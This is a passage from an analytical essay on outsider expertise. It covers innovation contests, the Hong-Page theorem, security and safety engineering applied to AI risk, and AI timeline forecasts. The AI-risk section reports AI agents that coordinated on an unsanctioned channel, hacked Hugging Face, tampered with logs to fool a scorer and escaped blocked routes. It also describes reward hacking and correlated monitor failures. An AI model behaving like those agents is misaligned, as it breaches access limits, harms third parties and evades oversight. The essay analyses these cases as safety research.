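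Finally, the contest rewards only the best answers. Suppose that 1,000 insiders and 1,000 outsiders attempt a hard problem. The insiders' answers score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The outsiders' answers average only 50, but they vary twice as much, with a standard deviation of 20. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the results look like this:

| Score | Insiders | Outsiders |
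|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 1 | 23 |
| 70 or more | 159 | 159 |
| 50 or more | 841 | 500 |
| Below 20 | 0 | 67 |

If a solution has to score at least 90, outsiders will supply about 94 per cent of the solutions. Yet a randomly picked outsider has a 98 per cent chance of failing, and will do worse than a randomly picked insider about two times in three. The chance that at least one outsider reaches 90 rises with the number who enter, from about 21 per cent with ten to about 90 per cent with a hundred.

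These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the spread of answers on InnoCentive in this way. But they show why a list of successful outsiders is poor evidence about the next outsider. The contest's sponsor can easily discard the 67 terrible answers, but someone who hears a single outsider on the radio and can't test the claim can't tell whether it is one of the 23 or one of the 67.

### Roofers, carpenters and skaters

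An experiment on safety equipment comes closer to measuring the typical outsider. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, looked for *analogous markets*, their term for groups of people who have similar problems in different settings. They chose roofers, carpenters and inline skaters, who often don't use their safety equipment because it is uncomfortable. Roofers' safety belts dig into the skin, carpenters sweat under their dust masks, and skaters' kneepads restrict their movement.

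Interviewers telephoned people from each group and asked for ideas about all three problems, allowing up to five minutes per problem. The analysis covered 71 people per group and 639 ideas. Experienced roofers, carpenters and skaters then rated the ideas for their own market without knowing whose they were. Everybody was an insider on one problem and an outsider on the other two, so the outsiders could not have been cleverer or more creative than the insiders. The researchers also made the first contact, so nobody took part because they already had a good idea.

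| Average rating, in standard deviations | Insiders' ideas | Outsiders' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Usefulness | 0.16 | −0.08 |

The outsiders' ideas were more novel but less useful than insiders' ideas, and the loss in usefulness was somewhat larger than the gain in novelty. Both differences tended to grow with the distance between the fields. Roofers and carpenters both work in building, and their ideas for each other were closer to an insider's than the ideas either group had for the skaters or the skaters had for them.

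The gain in novelty also varied widely, from close to zero for the least novel quarter of ideas to a peak of about 0.4 standard deviations around the 85th percentile. A manufacturer that wants a few unusual ideas and has engineers to make them practical should therefore ask outsiders, while a roofer who needs a more comfortable belt soon would do better to ask another roofer. Nobody in the experiment spent long on the task, so it can't show whether outsiders' ideas would have been as useful as insiders' if they had learned more about the equipment.

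### A biology problem without the biology

Programmers had a much better chance of being useful in a contest about the genes of the immune system. Each new antibody-producing cell makes its own antibody gene by joining segments from three sets, called V, D and J. It adds or loses a few letters of DNA at the joins, and mutations change others. Fewer than a hundred segments can produce roughly 10³⁰ different molecules. To make sense of a patient's antibodies, researchers have to work out which segments went into each gene, and they may have 100,000 genes to analyze.

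Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013), in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, turned a computational biology problem into a puzzle about text. Each long string consists of one piece from set A, one from set B and one from set C, with some letters changed, and the program has to identify the three pieces. They ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a programming competition website, with $6,000 in prizes. An automatic score combined accuracy and speed. Contestants could practise on public data, but the final score came from data they hadn't seen, so a program that had only memorized the public examples would do badly.

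The contest attracted 733 people, and 122 of them submitted programs. None was a computational biologist. Thirty programs were more accurate than a method based on MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health. That method got 72 per cent of the segments right. Sixteen programs also beat the 77 per cent scored by a program that Ramy Arnaout, one of the researchers, had written for the task. Eight reached 80 per cent, which was close to the highest score possible. The three fastest programs took 16 seconds to process a million sequences, compared with about 47 minutes for Arnaout's program and over four hours for MegaBLAST.

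These results are remarkable for two weeks' work, and they fit the pattern in the invented example. Three-quarters of the people who submitted a program failed to beat the accuracy of a general-purpose tool that anyone could already use. The researchers needed only the best few programs, which they could identify from the automatic scores.

It is also debatable how far outside their field the winners were. If a field is a set of questions, as Ballantyne proposes, the rewritten question belonged to computer science, and the programmers were experts in that field. People who understood the immune system had already crossed between the fields when they saw that the problem could be stated without mentioning it. They also made test data that imitated real antibody genes, including how often mutations occur. If the data had been unrealistic, the programmers would have written excellent programs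 for the wrong problem, and they could not have discovered the error from the puzzle alone.

Lakhani and colleagues disclose that one of them worked for TopCoder and another was a paid consultant to it. These ties could have influenced which problem they chose, but could hardly have affected the timings, which others can repeat. A later paper, *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* (2019), describes three more contests that produced large improvements on established methods. Because the researchers chose to highlight successes, the paper provides little evidence of how often such contests fail.

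### Does diversity trump ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a simulation and a theorem that seemed to support a more general claim, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". The result became very influential. According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, it has featured in a presentation to NASA and a brief to the US Supreme Court, and some writers have used it as part of a case against expertise.

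The simulation arranges 2,000 points in a circle and gives each a random height. A "problem solver" is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. This solver checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with steps of 4 and 13, and repeats the list until none of the three steps leads higher. In a group, one solver can continue where another got stuck. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers. Hong and Page found that ten solvers picked at random reached higher points together than the ten that did best alone.

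The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) repeated the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* and got the same result. Her lists of solvers suggest that this happened because the best solvers used many of the same steps. Three of the ten best used steps of 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and two others both used 4, 12 and 13. Together the ten used only ten different step lengths, while a random group that she prints used 19 of the possible 20. A group is stuck when none of its steps leads upwards. On random ground, that happens at about one point in 11 for a group with ten different steps and one in 20 for a group with 19, or roughly 180 points compared with 100.

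Thompson has a much lower opinion of the theorem. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that whenever one gets stuck short of the best answer another can improve on its result, that one solver is the best, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. If someone throws the die 50 times, the resulting group will almost certainly include all six solvers, which by assumption always reach the best answer together. If someone throws it 10,000 times and keeps the best 50 results, the group will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best solver, which sometimes fails, so the random group does better.

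As Thompson says, this does little more than restate the assumptions. An employer can't use it to decide whom to hire, because a real pool of applicants doesn't contain thousands of identical copies of each person. She also shows that the published theorem is false if any two answers have the same value. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) takes the criticism further and presents an opposing theorem called "Ability Trumps Diversity".

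Thompson's objection to the simulation is less convincing. Hong and Page measured the difference between two solvers by comparing their lists position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different although they contain the same steps. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible score on this measure, they did worse than a typical random group. She concludes that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, not diversity. But a group can get the highest score while using only ten different step lengths, so her test mainly shows that the measure is bad. People who all get stuck in the same places still gain little from working together.

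Jeppesen and Lakhani cite Hong and Page in support of broadcast search, but InnoCentive's contests worked differently from Hong and Page's models. In *Making the Difference*, Scott Page explains that the benefit in his models comes from combining people's tools, not from a portfolio of separate attempts. The contests mostly collected separate attempts. Only about a tenth of the solvers surveyed worked in teams, and about 80 per cent consulted nobody else.

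The simulated solvers also have an advantage that people who combine ideas from different fields often lack. They can measure the height of any point exactly, and they never move to a lower one. If each solver misjudged heights differently, one could undo another's progress, and a more varied group might end up lower than it started.

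## Security and safety engineers on AI risk

Security engineers and safety engineers have brought skills from older fields to the debate about AI. Security engineers protect systems such as bank networks from intruders, and they learn to look for untested assumptions. Safety engineers work on aircraft, railways and reactors, and they trace how ordinary parts and decisions can combine to cause an accident. Both skills have proved useful for judging whether a company has good grounds to call an AI system safe. They help much less in judging how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, though people who rely on them have made confident claims about that too.

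### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) gives the example of SmartWater, a liquid containing a code linked to one owner. People paint it on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first idea was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

The product relies on the assumption that the person whose code is on an object owns it, but the code only shows whose liquid it is. To find a gap like this, an engineer writes down what the system is supposed to guarantee, lists everything that must be true for the guarantee to hold, and asks who could make one of those things false. Schneier says this doesn't come naturally even to good engineers, because they spend their time thinking about how to make things work.

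Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that anyone who builds advanced AI needs a security mindset. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, he distinguishes this from ordinary paranoia, the more common habit of guarding against attacks one has already imagined. For example, an ordinarily paranoid designer adds strong protections to the password file. A better designer stores only scrambled versions that are very hard to turn back into passwords, and so no longer has to assume that those protections will hold.

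In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the philanthropist asks about a very new kind of system that might face "adverse optimization pressures". Training an AI system means searching an enormous number of possible behaviours for the ones that score best. If the scoring has a flaw, the search may find it, much as a burglar trying every window finds the open one. Yudkowsky thinks security skills transfer to AI because the two fields share a deep structure, in which something is searching for the gap. His argument therefore depends on a fact about machine learning as well as a skill from security.

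Quintin Pope (2023), who works on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals and values their designers intend, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a secure system. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can make it useless. Doubling a model's size usually makes it work better, whereas a rocket with double-sized fuel tanks may explode.

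Pope also argues that training an AI's values involves no adversary. Attackers adapt to security measures, so one that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none. But a training method that produces good values 99 per cent of the time will stay that reliable, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. Users do try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, but, as he puts it, "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself." He concedes that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he thinks researchers should aim never to create one, and that avoiding it is much easier than Yudkowsky believes.

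The point about swapped layers is weaker than it looks, because it shows that models survive careless changes, while security deals with changes chosen to do damage. Pope says that ChatGPT behaved well in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever user. The disagreement depends on whether AI systems, or the process that trains them, search for flaws in what their designers have built. In 2023, when chatbots mostly answered questions, there was little direct evidence either way.

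### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that can carry out long series of actions on a computer. Each was supposed to work alone and without unrestricted internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, a research group.

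The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out answers that would have earned them full marks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have handed theirs in.

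This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing is searching for the flaw. The agents looked for weaknesses in the test, then in OpenAI's network, then in another company's, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes a sequence much like the one Pope associates with human attackers. After agents took over an internal service in late June, OpenAI blocked the routes they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different flaw and reached the internet.

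Pope's argument was mainly about training, where the evidence against him is less direct. OpenAI found that one agent in training had copied a hidden answer through a flaw in the set-up and was rewarded for it, which made the behaviour more likely in future. Various kinds of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Training strengthens whatever scores well, including tricks the designers have missed, even though it isn't trying to defeat anybody. The incident supports Pope's advice in the same essay not to reward AIs for bad actions, and his admission that this wasn't easy.

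Some of the findings count against Yudkowsky's pessimism. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that tampered with records of their actions were trying to fool the scorer, not people, and they usually explained what they were doing in readable English. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the same test used the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot. LessWrong readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also pointed to an agent that called the attack malicious and did not take part. Yudkowsky was right that designers should expect agents to search for gaps, but it doesn't follow that designers can't close enough of them.

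Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could examine, and it could remove unpublished information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But OpenAI did not let them examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which anyone trying to use this incident to estimate the probability of catastrophe would need to know.

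### Accidents without a broken part

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software had both worked as specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents around cases like this. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her theory as saying that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken component.

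In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts break a system into parts and identify how each could fail. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes how they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the three scores to get a priority number. The detection score is normally higher when the failure is harder to notice. A rare but deadly fault (10 × 2 × 5) and a common but trivial one (2 × 10 × 5) both come to 100, so the number is at best a rough guide to what to fix first.

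Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the harm and works backwards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies it to an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. It has four stages:

1. The analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid, such as the theft of research, and the hazards that could lead to them. One of Mylius's hazards is an agent that creates unauthorised communication channels. Turning a hazard round gives a rule, in this case that agents must not create such channels.
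2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back. People, software and AI models all go on the same diagram.
3. For each order, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time, or to keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
4. The analyst then works out why each of these might happen. In one of Mylius's scenarios, a team notices an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down. The managers want to finish an important project, the security staff lack the authority to overrule them, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough.

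As in that last scenario, nothing was broken when the first message board appeared at OpenAI in May, two months before the break-in. The company had given its agents a shared password for an internal service that supplied them with software, and the agents used the service to leave each other notes. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the service was never meant to isolate its users from each other.

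The third stage also fits OpenAI's handling of the order to stop the test. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, so OpenAI did not give the order when it was needed. After the internal service failed in early July, OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests for too short a time because the leaders handling incidents had not grasped the importance of the message board. The final order came on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. By then Hugging Face had itself announced the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI had not known its agents were responsible.

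Mylius had named both the unauthorised channels and the delayed shutdown a year earlier. That is a good result for the method, though hits in a list of 18 hazards are easier to notice than misses. He also attributed the delay to commercial pressure, but OpenAI doesn't explain why its staff let the test continue. More tellingly, all six losses in his example fall on the AI company, so the harm to a firm like Hugging Face would not have appeared among them. Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses, but STPA provides no way to decide whose losses to count.

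OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the incident was an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. An agent had persisted with an impossible task in early May, and others were exchanging messages within days. A safety engineer would probably treat those events as an early version of the same accident.

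### Safeguards that fail together

Companies usually answer such worries by adding more safeguards. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 uses, or once in a million. But they may share a weakness, such as the same power supply or the same mistaken assumption. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *q* is the failure rate of each safeguard and a share β of its failures comes from a cause that disables both, then

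chance that both fail ≈ β × *q* + ((1 − β) × *q*)².

With *q* at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about one in 10,000. Because a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, this is about a hundred times the probability you would get by simple multiplication. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly lower it.

| Safeguards | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
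|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The risk also grows with the number of attempts. Over 10,000 uses, two independent safeguards have about a 1 per cent chance of failing together at least once. With the shared cause, the chance is about 63 per cent. Even the higher figure assumes that dangerous cases turn up by chance, so a safety engineer's calculation also has to account for the deliberate attacks that security engineers study. An intruder who looks for the one case in 1,000 will find it more often than chance would predict, and agents that share what they learn will find it faster still.

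OpenAI's barriers had shared weaknesses of this kind. The internal service that supplied the agents with software was also meant to reduce their contact with the outside world, and many workloads shared one password for it. The company concluded that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. That is sound advice, but it is hard to show that controls are independent, especially when some are AI models.

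A company might have one model do the work, a second monitor it and a third review the alarms. If all three learned from similar data by similar methods, whatever misleads the first may well mislead the others. Pope thinks powerful AI systems will resemble one another because they learn from much the same human text, and he uses this to argue for optimism. He cites research in which parts of separately trained models worked when joined together. But if the models are that similar, they probably make many of the same mistakes.

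The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a small example. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days, so they relied heavily on AI models to read them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the same behaviour, suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators saw no sign that either was lying, but both erred in the same direction, which is in one respect more worrying than if only one had lied.

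One case can't show how often this happens, but a company could measure it by giving two monitoring models the same 100,000 examples of known misbehaviour. If each misses one in 1,000, the first will miss about 100. The second will probably catch all of those if its errors are independent, but will miss about ten of them if a tenth of the errors are shared. Multiplying the two failure rates together isn't justified until somebody has run this test with examples as hard to detect as the ones the models will really face. Models from different companies would probably share fewer errors, though they too are trained on much of the same text.

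### Safety cases

In some industries, an engineer who thinks a system is safe has to put the argument in writing, in a document called a safety case. It begins with a claim, for example that agents in a certain test can't harm anyone outside the company. It then divides that claim into smaller ones, such as that the agents can't reach the internet and that staff will stop the test if they do. The writer has to give evidence for each smaller claim and state the assumptions behind it, so a critic can find the weakest point and challenge it. For OpenAI, that might have been the assumption that staff who saw an alarm would know what it meant.

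Researchers have proposed safety cases for AI, but Mylius argues that they can't give much assurance unless companies look for hazards systematically. The developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no structured method for finding hazards. He seems right that this is a weakness, although no method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. He cites a pilot at Google as evidence that STPA, a structured method of hazard analysis, takes little staff time. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects that, according to Google, would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been fixed. However, the pilot was about keeping services running, and it is easier to judge in hindsight what would have prevented an incident than to prevent a future one.

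In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The practitioners welcomed the structure that FMEA and STPA would bring but doubted that their employers would use these methods. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire an entirely new type of person.

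The practitioners also noticed a problem with transferring their skills. Safety engineers normally know what a system is for and where people will use it, but a language model has no single purpose, so an analysis that holds for a homework helper may be wrong for a medical adviser. Several also found it hard to define an AI system's boundaries or to separate the functions inside a model. These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, and nobody had yet tried the methods on a product. The interviews show that the skill needs a lot of adaptation, but not whether it would prevent harm.

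Rismani and colleagues add that the methods can't determine whether a technology should exist. An STPA of software that guesses people's gender from photographs might make the software slightly safer, but it wouldn't address the objection that such guesses shouldn't be automated at all.

The analysis takes so much work that people have been tempted to give it to AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs STPA, and finds hazards such as unlogged requests to the model and reports released with unresolved errors. If an AI tool writes the safety case for a similar AI, the two may also share a blind spot.

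### What companies mean by "safe"

Safety engineers have complained that AI companies use their vocabulary but not their methods. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, says that the companies' techniques focus on making the model's output more acceptable and reliable, and that more reliable software isn't necessarily safer. Persistence was useful in OpenAI's agents, but it became dangerous when they had an impossible task and a way to reach another company's computers.

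Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has herself proposed using STPA on AI, and Sarah Myers West make a related criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They compare AI with nuclear power, where the first risk analyses, during the Cold War, helped set how much danger society would accept. Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI, so a model that a company calls safe has not met any accepted standard.

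De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how leading AI companies use the word "safety" in public documents. They conclude that this language strengthens the companies' authority and makes it seem normal for safety to be experimental. Their close reading of these documents can show how the companies present themselves, but not whether their systems are dangerous. Anderson gives a reason to be wary of this presentation in *Security Engineering*, a standard textbook. Decision-makers often have incentives to choose visible safeguards over effective ones, as when airports screen passengers carefully but let most ground staff through unchecked. A published safety framework is a visible safeguard, and how staff respond to an alarm is a better test of it.

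Some people in AI safety would not accept the engineers' claim to the word "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field, and questions the popular idea that the field is a branch of safety engineering. That doubt is reasonable for research on, say, what values an AI should have, but much less convincing when a company tells the public that a particular system won't hurt them.

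### From weak assurance to extinction

If a company's safety case treats two monitors as independent and an engineer shows that they aren't, the company should repair the argument or stop relying on it. The engineer doesn't need to know what the system would have done, just as Gelman didn't need to know the true infection rate in Santa Clara County. But a flaw in the argument for safety isn't evidence of disaster, any more than the gap Fisher found in the surveys of smokers was evidence for a gene. The system may still be safe, although nobody should use it until somebody has checked.

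The engineers' methods don't supply the missing probability. STPA doesn't estimate how likely anything is. FMEA does ask for a likelihood, but one researcher interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said of future risks from AI, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely." Engineers who can estimate the probability of a rare accident usually have long records of how often the parts fail and how people respond. There are no such records for AI systems far more capable than today's. Whether a break-in at one company could lead to human extinction also depends on what future systems will try to do, whether they could succeed, and who would stop them, and knowing how to find a gap in a network answers only a small part of that.

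People on both sides have made claims that security and safety engineering can't support. Pope describes Yudkowsky as arguing that AI is almost certain to end humanity, but the security mindset alone can't justify that confidence. AlgoSoc's article errs in the opposite direction when it says that only science fiction offers any proof that superintelligence could exist. The article draws on the history of safety engineering to criticize the companies' methods, but that history contains very little about how capable AI will become.

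Engineers can assess a particular system without putting a probability on extinction. They can tell a regulator that a test cannot be reliably stopped, or that its three safeguards all depend on one password. If a government sets a limit on how much risk the public should bear, engineers can also say whether the evidence shows that the system meets it, but Khlaaf and Myers West think that choosing the limit calls for democratic debate.

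## Generalist analysts' forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

Engineers can assess existing AI systems, but they can't say how soon much more powerful ones will arrive. The best-known forecasts of when that will happen come from a handful of generalists. Their *timelines* give dates by which AI should reach certain milestones, and their models of *takeoff* describe how quickly it might go from doing some of people's work to outperforming everyone at all of it. By December 2026, anyone could check the early stages of these forecasts. The generalists had predicted AI's test scores a year ahead fairly well, but had done much worse at predicting changes in the pace of progress. Their main predictions, about AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, remain unresolved.

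Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the first of the influential reports in 2020, has a degree in computer science and worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on the dangers of AI. Tom Davidson, who studied physics and philosophy, extended her model there in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo trained in philosophy and reviewed the Good Judgment Project's methods in 2019. He published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 and later worked at OpenAI. In 2025 he wrote another scenario, *AI 2027*, with four co-authors, including Eli Lifland, a computer science graduate with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. All of these people could build or follow a quantitative model, but none had made a career of machine-learning research.

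### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a project would be able to afford the computing power to train "transformative AI", meaning a model whose effects would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody knew how much computing that would take, so she used the human brain as a guide. Her main formula was

operations needed = operations per second of experience × seconds per trial × number of trials.

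Cotra set the first figure at 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The number of trials depends on the size of the network, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable numbers, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. A trial is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. That might be a second for a model that predicts the next word, or years for one that must carry out long plans. She called the length of a trial her biggest source of uncertainty. About 10¹⁴ trials of 30,000 seconds each, or about eight hours, would take 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

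She also made estimates from other starting points and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes these in a summary of her report.

| Starting point | Typical operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, trials of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-like network, trials of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
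| Brain-like network, trials of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Network with one adjustable number per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Everything nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Far more than any of these suggests | | 10% |

The second half of the calculation is about money. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. She expected spending to double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Together these multiply the effective computing power available to a project by about 2.5 a year. The largest model of 2020, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train, so a project that needed 3 × 10³⁴ would have to wait for growth by a factor of 3 × 10¹¹:

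log(3 × 10¹¹) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 29 years, or 2049.

Her full model, which used every row of the table and let growth slow as it approached its limits, gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### The input that went wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Epoch found that effective computing power had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, combining a factor of 3.6 from more computing with a factor of 3.0 from better algorithms. Putting those rates into Cotra's calculation shows how much each one mattered.

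| Growth assumed | Yearly factor | Year in which 3 × 10³⁴ becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5 | 2049 |
| The same, but with the measured progress in algorithms | 5.6 | 2035 |
| Measured rates throughout | 10.7 | 2031 |

Astral Codex Ten says Cotra expected growth of 3.6 times a year, which would make the first date 2041. The difference may be because she expected a burst of spending before 2025. Either way, most of the error came from the forecast's assumptions about algorithms.

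Extrapolating prices and budgets takes only general modelling skills, and Cotra was close on both. Judging how fast algorithms improve takes knowledge of machine learning. She relied mainly on a paper showing that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to discover, than on tasks as easy as AlexNet's. A specialist might have warned her that AlexNet was a poor guide, although specialists had not yet measured the difference either.

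Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this and objected that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also said that she should have used ranges for such inputs, because single values made the result look too certain. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to the early dates that many forecasters now expect.

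Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* also discusses a more sweeping objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder who wrote about the security mindset. He thought the brain's use of energy and computation was almost no guide to what a machine would need, and that researchers would probably find a new approach that made the whole calculation irrelevant. He concluded that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra's median, and he seems to have been right that her median was too late. But the later review found no such approach by early 2026, and keeping only the most plausible anchor would hardly have changed the model's date. Alexander, who wrote both reviews, is not a neutral judge of this dispute, since *AI 2027* also relies on extending trends.

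### The feedback loop

Cotra's model assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, includes AI's own contribution to that improvement. In his model, better AI does more of the research, which speeds up the development of even better AI.

A simplified example shows why this loop can start slowly and then speed up. If AI does 20 per cent of research tasks instantly, people do only the other 80 per cent, so they finish 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. At 50 per cent they finish twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the extra work the next one takes.

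According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's main result was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Adding the loop moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox redid the calculation in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth rates, he got 2030.

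An economist could build most of Davidson's model without having trained a neural network. But its results depend on how much harder it is to automate the last fifth of research than the first, and on how far progress depends on experiments rather than thought. These are questions about machine learning, and researchers in that field had little data on them in 2023. Davidson also took most of his estimate of the computing power needed for advanced AI from Cotra, so his model has the same faults as her estimate.

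### Two scenarios

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" forecast the next five years year by year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) credit it with anticipating models that reason in writing before they answer, American controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. That is impressive, though a forecaster's own list of successes is weak evidence without a list of failures. At least one dated prediction was too slow. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was in the top tenth of players in an online league by November 2022.

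*AI 2027* is much more detailed. In it, a fictional company automates all its coding early in 2027 and develops superintelligence by the end of the year. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were later. For example, if the chance is 15 per cent in 2027 and slightly less in each following year, 2027 is the most likely year even though human-level AI will probably arrive later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they had accepted a greater risk of being wrong in exchange for detail.

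In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who writes under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the model behind the dates. The model started from METR's measurements of *time horizons*, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, timed by how long they take people. It extended the trend until AI could do any coding task that the best engineers can. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

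A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so the starting point makes little difference. AI that can manage 15-minute tasks today would reach tasks that take a person 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, in 38 months. AI that can manage only one-second tasks, which are 900 times shorter, would get there in 52 months. With steady six-month doublings, the two would take 56 and 115 months.

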